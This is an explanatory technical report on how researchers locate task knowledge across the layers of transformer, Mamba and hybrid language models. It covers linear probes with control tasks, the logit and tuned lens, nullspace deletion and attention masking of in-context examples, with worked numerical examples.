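# Where task knowledge sits across the layers of language models, and how layer-wise sensitivity probes locate it

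## Layers, hidden states and what it means to locate knowledge

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The layers share one or a few designs, but each has its own weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Layers near the input are called "shallow" or "early", and those near the output are called "deep" or "late".

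People who want to correct a fact in a model, make the model smaller or retrain part of it on a small budget have to decide which layers to change. Researchers have developed several methods for locating the layers that hold the knowledge for a task, but these methods often point to different layers in the same model. Understanding how they can disagree requires knowing what a layer does and what each method measures.

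### One prompt through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. Each layer then modifies the vector at every token position. The vector at a given position after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_l$.

A transformer layer has two parts. The first is attention, which several attention heads carry out side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the weight that position $i$ places on an earlier position $j$ (or on itself) as

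$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head then adds up the values of all these positions in proportion to their weights. In the example, the query at the last token, "is", may match the key at "France", and the head then carries information about France to the last position. Attention is the only part of a transformer layer that moves information between positions.

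The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential view that this step works as a memory lookup. Each column of the first matrix detects a pattern, and when that pattern occurs in the hidden state, the network adds the matching row of the second matrix to the output. This suggests a mechanism by which weights could store a fact such as the capital of France.

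Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, so that for the layer as a whole

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

where $f_l$ stands for everything the layer computes (its attention part also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which the shorthand leaves out). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. They describe layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it, by which they mean multiplying the stream by a weight matrix and adding a vector back in. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more matrix, the output projection. This yields a score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If all goes well, "Paris" has the highest.

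Written out over all $L$ layers, the update says that the final hidden state is the embedding plus the sum of what every layer added:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Whatever layer 5 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of something already in the stream. Finding a fact in the hidden state after layer 30 therefore doesn't show which layer put it there. Some of a model's knowledge can also sit outside the layers. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, just an embedding table and an output projection. The product of the two can still approximate how often one token follows another, and so capture, for instance, that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

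### State-space layers and hybrids

Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a transformer has to keep them in a cache that grows with the text. State-space models avoid this. The best known is Mamba, and Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, frame the trade-off as one of compression: attention does not compress the context at all, which makes it effective and expensive, while a recurrent model squeezes the context into a state of fixed size and can only be as good as that state. The successor Mamba-2 has a simpler update, which Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write in a form close to this one:

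$$s_t = \alpha_t\, s_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top s_t$$

At token $t$ the layer multiplies its old state $s_{t-1}$ by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, adds the new input $x_t$ along the direction $B_t$, and reads its output $y_t$ from the state through $C_t$. If $\alpha_t$ were 0.9 at every step, a token's contribution would fall to about half a percent of its original size after fifty tokens; at 0.999, about 95 percent would remain. The layer computes $\alpha_t$, $\gamma_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token, so it can retain one token's contribution while letting another's fade. Gu and Dao call this selection. On a task that required copying certain tokens from irregular positions, the Mamba architecture reached 99.8 percent accuracy with selection and 56.4 percent when an older, non-selective state-space layer replaced the selective one. Lahoti and colleagues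 show that $C$ corresponds to the queries in attention, $B$ to the keys and $x$ to the values, with decay over distance in place of a transformer's softmax.

Two features of Mamba complicate comparisons by depth. First, Gu and Dao merged the feed-forward part into the same block as the recurrence, and two such blocks have roughly as many parameters as one transformer layer. A Mamba model with 130 million parameters thus has 24 layers, while Pythia-160M, a transformer of the same width, has 12, so "layer 10" means something different in each. Second, a Mamba model has two kinds of state. The recurrent state $s_t$ runs along the text inside one layer, while the hidden state $h_l$ runs up the stack as in a transformer, since Mamba keeps the additive update. In this report, "hidden state" always means $h_l$. However, Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that the software for a Mamba block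 returns the block's output and the earlier stream separately. Anyone who saves only the stream is one layer behind, and near either end of the stack the saved vector differs from the true one by more than 90 percent in relative size.

A hybrid model mixes attention layers with state-space layers or with linear-attention layers, a related design that also carries a fixed-size state. The aim is to do most of the processing with recurrent layers, which take less compute, and to use a few attention layers for exact lookup. Most hybrids alternate the two kinds of layer. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, study two such families: Qwen3.5, with three linear-attention layers for every attention layer, and Granite 4.0, with four attention layers out of 40. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) explains that others, such as Falcon-H1, run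 the two mechanisms in parallel within each layer and add their outputs. Hybrids are now also built at large scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines Mamba and attention layers and has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token.

### Three things called task knowledge

"Task knowledge" can mean at least three different things, and searches for them may well find them in different places.

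One kind of knowledge is a fact stored in the weights. The prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain the answer, so the model has to supply "Paris" from its weights. A second kind is an answer given in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues give the model a short dictionary with entries such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood" and ask for the value of mango. The pairing is arbitrary, so the model can't rely on training and has to find the entry and copy the value. A third kind is a task that the model infers from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the weights.

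Several lines of evidence suggest that models use different mechanisms to draw on information in the prompt and knowledge in memory. Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each of its 32 layers in turn and sent the hidden state straight to the output projection. Accuracy on the dictionary task stayed at chance until they kept layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer, and then jumped. Accuracy on six general benchmarks rose gradually. With 24 layers, the model had 94 percent of its full above-chance accuracy on the dictionary task and 47 percent on the benchmarks. The benchmarks test common-sense reasoning as well as stored facts, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate prompt from memory.

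Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two kinds of attention head in 12 models on tasks inferred from examples. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, while function-vector heads compute a compact encoding of the task. Performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The example with opposites fits more than one category, because the model infers the task from the prompt but must take the word "late" from its weights. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) separates in-context tasks like this one from those whose answer lies in the prompt. The two groups of tasks activated different heads in every model it covers except one Mamba model.

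Prompt and memory can also conflict. If a prompt states that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital, both Lyon and Paris are defensible answers. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore the context in such cases. A test of where an answer comes from has to establish whether it is testing the use of the prompt or of memory.

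Even a stored fact may not be a single object. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found groups of weights that matter for a fact in one task format but not for the same fact in another, and this result was consistent across four models and five datasets. If it holds up, we can't say which layer stores the capital of France without specifying the task format used to ask for it.

### What a layer score can answer

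A layer score assigns one number to each layer, and the layer profile is the curve of these numbers over depth. Researchers use layer scores to answer four different questions.

| Question | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Is the information readable here? | Trains a simple classifier, a linear probe, to predict the information from the layer's hidden states |
| Does the output depend on this layer? | Removes or replaces what the layer contributes and checks the model's answer |
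| Does a disturbance here spread? | Alters the hidden states at this layer and measures the change further on |
| Does training change this layer? | Compares the layer's weights before and after further training |

These four measure different properties of a layer, not a single underlying importance.

A probe can read information at a layer even if the model does not use it there. In a minimal example from Jiang, a hidden state contains the same quantity $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the later layers use only the first copy. A probe that reads the second copy works perfectly, yet deleting that copy does not change the model's behaviour. Deleting the first copy makes the model fail, although a newly trained probe still finds $y$ in what remains. Damage from a deletion therefore does not show that the information is gone. Jiang also found that in every pretrained model he ran, the layer where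 a probe worked best was several layers deeper than the layer where deletion did the most damage.

Saying that the output depends on a layer is also ambiguous, because the model may need the layer to answer correctly, or the layer may determine which answer the model gives. Zeng and colleagues tested both on groups of three consecutive linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5-9B. In the removal test, they set the group's linear-attention output to zero. In the transplant test, they took the group's output at the final position from a prompt about one dictionary key and inserted it into a prompt about another, to see whether the model would answer the first prompt's question instead. Removing the first group reduced accuracy to 0.01, but transplanting its output never redirected the answer, so the group was necessary without carrying anything specific to the question. Removing the group just before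 layer 19 left accuracy at 1.00, but transplanting its output redirected the answer in 99 percent of cases, so that group could determine the answer without being necessary. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since later attention layers can recover the answer when the group is missing. In two smaller models without this backup, removing the corresponding group cut accuracy to 0.13 in one and zero in the other.

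How far a disturbance spreads depends partly on where it starts. If every layer enlarged any disturbance by 5 percent, one that entered 30 layers before the output would arrive at 4.3 times its original size, and one that entered 5 layers before the output would arrive at 1.3 times. The early layer would look far more sensitive even though all the layers behaved identically, and the difference would tell us nothing about the knowledge stored in either. A disturbance can also grow large in the hidden states without changing the answer, if it lies in directions that the output projection weights lightly.

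A layer that the model relies on heavily may already do what a new task requires, in which case further training leaves it nearly unchanged. Much of this work uses LoRA adapters, which keep the original weight matrix $W$ frozen and train only a small addition $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Researchers can place adapters in chosen layers only, and can use the size of $\Delta W$ in a layer to measure how much training changed that layer. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, call this size the layer's plasticity. They call the rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) when they bypass the layer its necessity. They argue that plasticity and necessity are different properties and should not be treated as noisy measurements of a single ranking.

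### Yardsticks

Most of these tests end by comparing two probability distributions, two vectors or two rankings, and a few formulas cover nearly all of these comparisons.

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $P$ favours. It has two awkward properties: exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, and the result is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ considers possible. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, use to compare a model's output before and after they disturb a layer, removes both by measuring each distribution against their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

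$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and the intact model gives $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ while the disturbed one gives $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$, so $M = (0.7, 0.3)$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087$. Their mean is about 0.10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The largest possible value is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The measure does not account for meaning, so a shift of probability from "Paris" to "Rome" counts as much as an equal shift from "Paris" to "paris".

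Hidden states are vectors, and they are usually compared by cosine similarity, $\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. A large component that two vectors share can hide a difference between them. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have opposite second entries but a similarity of 0.98. Ferrando and colleagues report that even randomly chosen hidden states in language models can have a similarity close to 1. A similarity of 0.98 between a clean and a disturbed run therefore means little unless we know the similarity between unrelated inputs.

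To compare two layer profiles, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the scores by their ranks. For $n$ layers without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between layer $i$'s two ranks. Identical orderings give 1 and reversed orderings −1. Suppose four layers have necessity scores of 5.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and plasticity scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.9. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 2, 3, 1, the squared differences add up to 18, and $\rho = -0.8$. Had the first layer's necessity been 0.5 instead of 5.0, the ranks and the correlation would have stayed the same, although one layer would no longer have stood out from the rest.

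## Reading what each layer contains

A hidden state is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need a tool to interpret it. They mostly use either a small classifier trained on the hidden states or the model's own output projection. Both produce one score per layer, and both can detect information that the model never uses.

### Linear probes

A probe experiment starts with inputs whose correct labels the researcher knows. Suppose we want to find where a model represents whether a text places London in England or in France. We write a few hundred texts of each kind, run them through the model, and save the hidden state at one token position after every layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each layer $l$ we then train a separate classifier

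$$p(\text{label} \mid h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_l h_l + b_l)$$

on perhaps four fifths of the saved vectors and measure its accuracy on the rest. A model with 32 layers needs 32 classifiers, and their accuracies form the layer profile. A linear classifier can only weight the entries of the hidden state and add them up. A high score therefore suggests that the information was already laid out along some direction, and that the classifier did not have to work it out.

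Even so, a linear classifier can learn a good deal by itself. A probe for parts of speech could score well by memorising that the hidden state for "walk" goes with "verb", one word at a time, even if the model represented no grammar at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on it. Only memorisation can succeed at this control task. The selectivity of the probe is then

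$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A probe with 95 percent accuracy on the real task and 90 percent on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation could explain most of its performance. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is a good reason to prefer them.

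Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accepted the need for a baseline but objected to the control task. It always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control is to memorise each word's label and guess for unseen words, so the subtraction compares two rather different problems.

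*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper trains one set of control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

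Without a control, a rising profile is hard to interpret. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes on three small GPT-2 models to tell sentiment, arithmetic and question-answering prompts apart. In the largest model, accuracy rose steeply in the second half of the layers and approached 90 percent near the output. They concluded that later layers hold more task-relevant information. But they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and ran no control task. Arithmetic and sentiment prompts share few words, so the probe may have been recognising vocabulary. A separate test of the same model's final layer gave 73 percent, so the accuracy figures do not look very stable.

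### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs neither labels nor training. It takes the hidden state after layer $l$, applies the normalisation step that normally comes just before the output, and multiplies by the output projection $W_U$:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The result is a probability for every vocabulary entry, as if the model had stopped after layer $l$. For "The capital of France is", we can watch for the layer at which "Paris" overtakes its rivals. (LayerTracer, a later method, looks for the layer where the probability of the final answer token shifts, and its name for that layer is the "task particle".)

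In early layers the top-ranked tokens often make no sense, but these layers may still contain relevant information. Training fitted $W_U$ only to the hidden state after the last layer, and the lens in effect leaves out the updates that later layers add to the residual stream.

Suppose, for example, that hidden states have two entries, and the output projection uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome". After some middle layer, a prompt about France gives $(1, 3)$ and a prompt about Italy gives $(-1, 5)$. The later layers add $(4, 0)$ to both, so the model ends with $(5, 3)$ and $(3, 5)$ and answers both correctly. At the middle layer, however, the lens gives "Rome" for both prompts, even though the hidden states already contain the difference that leads to the two final answers.

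Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the wider problem representational drift: the same feature may take a different form in different layers. They found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that in one illustrated case nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. Their tuned lens adds a trained matrix $A_l$ and offset $b_l$ for each layer:

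$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, not the model, to bring $p_l$ as close as possible in KL divergence to the model's final distribution. In the example above, an offset of $(4, 0)$ is enough to correct the reading. If a layer stored the two scores swapped or rotated, the matrix could reverse that. Belrose and colleagues report that the tuned lens gave the actual next token more probability than the logit lens did, and that its predictions were closer to the final output.

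The tuned lens is a set of probes trained to predict the model's own output. If it predicts "Paris" from layer 10, a linear map can anticipate the answer from that hidden state, but the model may still do most of the computation in later layers. The logit lens and the tuned lens can also detect the answer at different layers for the same prompt, because the logit lens tests whether the answer is already in the output format, while the tuned lens tests whether a linear map could put it there.

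### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

*How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early layer-by-layer study of modern language models, examined information provided in the prompt, using LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 50 well-known facts, ChatGPT wrote passages supporting the fact and passages supporting a false alternative, 100 of each kind. For example, the false passages about the film director Mike Flanagan described him as a graphic designer. Each prompt consisted of one passage followed by the same question, and a linear probe used the hidden states of the question's tokens to predict which version had come before. Because the question never changed, differences between its hidden states came from the passage. A test with extra line breaks suggested that shifts in position had little effect.

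Many layers reached such high accuracy that accuracy no longer distinguished them. Ju and colleagues therefore used a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_l \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_l)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of allowed classifiers, in this case linear ones. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the average prediction error, in bits, of the best classifier in the family when its input is blank, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_l)$ is the same quantity when the input is the hidden state $h_l$. With two equally common labels, the first term is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.6 has an error of $-\log_2 0.6 \approx 0.74$ bits, so the measure is 0.26. A probe that assigns it 0.99 scores about 0.99, although both probes are 100 percent accurate. A negative value means that the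 probe did worse on new examples than a classifier with no input.

At the last token of the question, the measure rose with depth, and Ju and colleagues concluded that the models encode more context knowledge in their upper layers. The measure rose earlier in the two smaller models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose slowly and fell somewhat in the last few layers. In early layers, tokens that named the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", carried more of the information than other tokens. In later layers, the other tokens carried more, probably because attention had moved the information to them.

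To rule out help from memory, Ju and colleagues also invented a fact, the password of the president's laptop, in four random versions. They then added passages of irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. With four passwords the maximum is 2 bits. In the chat version of the 70-billion model, which has 80 layers, the averages at the last token were as follows (layers counted from 0):

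| Irrelevant passages | Layers 30–34 | Layers 35–39 | Layers 45–49 | Layers 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.83 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 1.78 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.44 | 1.65 | 0.43 |

Ju and colleagues describe the loss in the middle layers as gradual forgetting, caused by interference from the new text. But the models still answered with nearly 100 percent accuracy, so the password may well have survived in the hidden states of the original passage, where attention in a later layer could retrieve it. If so, the extra text only delayed the password's arrival at the last token. A probe at one position cannot distinguish delay from forgetting. In either case, unrelated text moved the point where the password became clearly readable about ten layers deeper, which makes it hard to treat the profile as showing where the password is stored.

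### Facts stored in the weights

To test where a model stores facts, the prompt must not contain the answer. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, asked Llama models about 50 chemical elements in 11 phrasings, such as "The atomic number of Mg is". At each layer, they trained a linear regression to predict the atomic number from the hidden state at the last token. Their score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

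The scores were already high in the middle layers. Lei and Cooper then applied the logit lens to Llama 3 8B. The probability of the token the model finally produced began to rise only in later layers. Easy tokens such as "and" entered the top 50 fairly early, while number tokens such as "12" entered much later. The atomic number could thus be read with the probe in the middle of the stack, but with the lens only towards the end.

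The information a probe could read near the output depended on the next token. In the early and middle layers, a probe could read an element's group (its column in the periodic table) about as well from prompts about the atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. In later layers, this unrequested information became harder to read. The group also became harder to read there when Lei and Cooper rephrased the prompt as a question, because the natural next token was then "The" instead of a number. A weak reading in a late layer may therefore reflect the grammar of the answer more than a lack of knowledge.

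The middle-layer scores may not reflect the model's knowledge, because every prompt names the element. If a probe sees magnesium in some phrasings during training and in others during testing, it can learn the link between "Mg" and 12 by itself, which is the problem that control tasks address. In a second experiment, which provides firmer evidence, Lei and Cooper fitted several geometric shapes, including a three-dimensional spiral, to the hidden states of the elements. They computed where a target element should lie from its place on the shape and the other elements' hidden states, then inserted this vector at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, in a prompt that did not name the element. With the best spirals, over 70 percent of the model's answers came within 2 of the right atomic number, while shuffled arrangements performed poorly. The later layers can evidently use this structure when it is supplied,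 but the experiment does not show whether they need it in ordinary operation.

### From readable to used

Jiang tested that step directly, using tasks in which a quantity is known exactly at every token. In the parity task, the model reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. In permutation composition, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model reports their current order. In the bracket task, the model reports how many brackets are open. Jiang trained 4-layer models on these tasks from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained models Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Mamba-130M.

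The probes passed a strict control. When Jiang shuffled the labels across sequences, control probes stayed at the baseline, while real probes came close to perfect accuracy on parity and brackets. The information was certainly in the hidden states. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers commonly take the unit direction $w$ along which the probe reads and remove it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

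If the model's accuracy then collapses, they conclude that it relied on the information, and if accuracy doesn't change, they conclude that it did not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information. Jiang checked this by training a new probe on $h'$. On parity in Mamba, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one scored 0.988. New probes recovered the information in every combination of model and task, even after Jiang deleted all the directions that the first probe used.

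The earlier two-copy example, $h = (y, y)$, shows why. A probe that reads only the second entry has $w = (0, 1)$, and deleting this direction leaves $(y, 0)$. If the probe reads only the first entry, $w = (1, 0)$ and deletion leaves $(0, y)$. Either way, a new probe can read the remaining copy.

A probe can also mix the copies. Suppose it weights the second entry four times as heavily because that entry is less noisy. Then $w = (1, 4)/\sqrt{17}$, and the deletion gives

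$$h' = (y, y) - \frac{5y}{17}(1, 4) = \left(\tfrac{12}{17}y,\ -\tfrac{3}{17}y\right)$$

Both entries still reveal $y$. Only a probe that weighted the two copies equally would have erased it in one step.

Iterative nullspace projection deals with this by training a probe, deleting its directions, and repeating the process on what is left until a new probe does no better than chance. The nullspace of a probe is the set of directions it ignores, and each round projects the hidden states onto it. In the two-copy example, two rounds leave $(0, 0)$, an empty hidden state on which any model would fail. Jiang therefore deleted the same number of random directions at the same layer and compared the damage.

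The figures below give the accuracy lost as a share of the model's accuracy above chance, so 100 percent means the model did no better than guessing. The single deletion took place at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The other two were at the shallowest layer where the probe came within half a point of that accuracy.

| Task and model | One probe direction | Repeated deletion | Random directions |
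|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 3.6% | 71% | 2.4% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.02% | 89% | 1.3% |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 19% | 92% | 42% |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 0.7% | 71% | 10% |

Repeated deletion indicates that Mamba uses the parity information in its last layers, although a single deletion suggests it doesn't. The parity results are persuasive because random deletion did so little damage. The comparison is weaker on brackets, at least for Pythia, where random deletion caused a 42 percent drop. Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions, a third of the 768 dimensions in these models, and deleting that much does harm no matter what is removed.

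The erasure was also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 training runs reached chance before the limit, and a probe could still read parity in Mamba at 0.635, against a chance level of 0.5. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points for Pythia on parity. The random subspaces had the same number of directions as the deleted ones but may have carried a different amount of the hidden state's variation. Because the method uses linear probes, it may also miss information stored nonlinearly.

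The gap between the most readable layer and the layer where a single deletion does the most damage appeared only on the bracket task. Counting layers from 0, readability peaked at layer 11 and deletion damage at layer 7 in Pythia-160M, at 22 and 9 in Pythia-410M, and at 23 and 19 in Mamba. On parity and permutations, both measures peaked at the last layer in Pythia-160M, and no layer in Mamba stood out from the random controls.

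Some of the gap also comes from picking the maximum of a nearly flat curve. In Pythia-160M, bracket depth was almost perfectly readable from layer 6 onwards. The shallowest layer within half a point of the best was between layers 6 and 10, depending on the training run, which is much closer to layer 7. Picking the maximum can be misleading, as in the 4-layer Mamba, where the best probe layer for brackets was the third in two training runs and the fourth in the other two. Deleting the third layer reduced performance by 12 to 14 percent, while deleting the fourth had no effect. The two layers were tied in the probe results, but averaging over the runs would have made the tie look like variation between models.

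The contrast in the pretrained Mamba is harder to dismiss. Between layers 19 and 23, the damage from deleting one direction fell from 46 percent to 0.7 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose to 99 percent. The information was most readable at the end of the stack, where no single direction mattered much.

### Profiles that change with the task

The same small transformer gave quite different profiles on the three tasks. The scores here are probe accuracies rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

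| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Bracket depth | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first version of Jiang's paper, from June 2026, presented this as its main result, along with the finding that state-space models had different profiles from transformers. It proposed that tasks with a running state, such as parity, follow one pattern and bracket tasks another. The revision calls this an observation. Jiang wrote down predictions for three further tasks before training any models on them, and none held for both a transformer and Mamba. The revised paper drops the classification of tasks and puts the failure of single-direction deletion first.

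One controlled comparison shows that the training target can shape a profile. Jiang trained two groups of 4-layer transformers on the same bracket strings, one to report the type of the innermost open bracket and the other to report the number of open brackets. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type. After the third layer, the probe scored 0.96 in the first group and 0.54 in the second, with chance at 0.5 for both. The inputs and architecture were identical, so the difference came from what the models had learned to predict. The difference did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters.

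The revision also corrected a measurement error that had made Mamba look unusual. A transformer block returns the updated stream as one vector, but a Mamba block returns two outputs, which researchers have to add together before comparing the architectures. In the first version, Jiang fitted the probe to one vector and deleted its direction from another, and therefore found no layer in the pretrained Mamba where deletion did serious damage. The 46 percent loss at layer 19 appeared once both steps used the sum. A similar mismatch can occur at Pythia's last layer, where the software returns the hidden state after the final normalisation, while a deletion acts on the state before it.

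## Blanking the context at one layer

A blunter method than deleting one direction from the hidden state at every position is to remove all information at some positions. Researchers make the examples in a prompt unavailable after a certain layer and check whether the model can still answer. If it can, the later layers did not need the examples. LayerTracer, a diagnostic framework from 2026, repeats this test at every layer. Its designers conclude that deep layers hold consolidated knowledge and that shallow layers are fragile. Earlier researchers used nearly the same intervention to answer a narrower question.

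### Hiding the examples from a chosen layer onward

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, wanted to know how deep in the stack a model has worked out that it should translate. In the plainest version of their prompts, five sentences with their translations came first, then a new sentence. The only labels were "Q:" and "A:", so nothing but the examples revealed the task. From a chosen layer to the end of the stack, they blocked all attention to the examples by adding a term to the attention score:

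$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_j\right), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the context} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero, and the weights on the remaining tokens still add up to one. After the chosen layer, the model can attend only to the hidden states of the new sentence and the text it generates. Sia and colleagues raised this layer one step at a time and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

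The curves had three phases. When the mask began in the first layers, translation failed almost completely. In the middle of the stack, starting the mask one layer later could raise the score by more than 20 points. After that the curves were flat, and hiding the examples made hardly any difference. The plateau began around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. In LLaMA 7B it began around layer 14 of 32 for translation into English and around layer 18 for translation into French.

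In the revised version of their study, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh attribute the plateau to earlier layers, which have already moved task information from the examples into the query's hidden states. The examples are then redundant, and skipping them could save 45 percent of the computation in one of their cases.

A control experiment shows the limits of that redundancy. When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the whole input, including the sentence to translate, GPT-Neo and LLaMA 7B never matched their normal performance, however late the mask began. Their late layers still used the prompt, though not the examples. The newer Llama 3.1 models did reach a point after which they no longer needed any input token, but it came only a few layers before the end. In code generation, StarCoder2, a model specialised in code, showed a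 sharp transition, while Llama 2, which programs poorly, improved only gradually as the mask began later. A clear "task recognition" layer seems to require a task that the model does well.

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same mask to 15 two-step tasks, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, examples such as "fast → Slow" require the model to find the antonym and capitalise it. When the mask began at an intermediate layer, the model often completed only one step and gave "slow" in lower case, but it gave the full answer when the mask began later. The model can therefore absorb different pieces of information from the examples at different depths.

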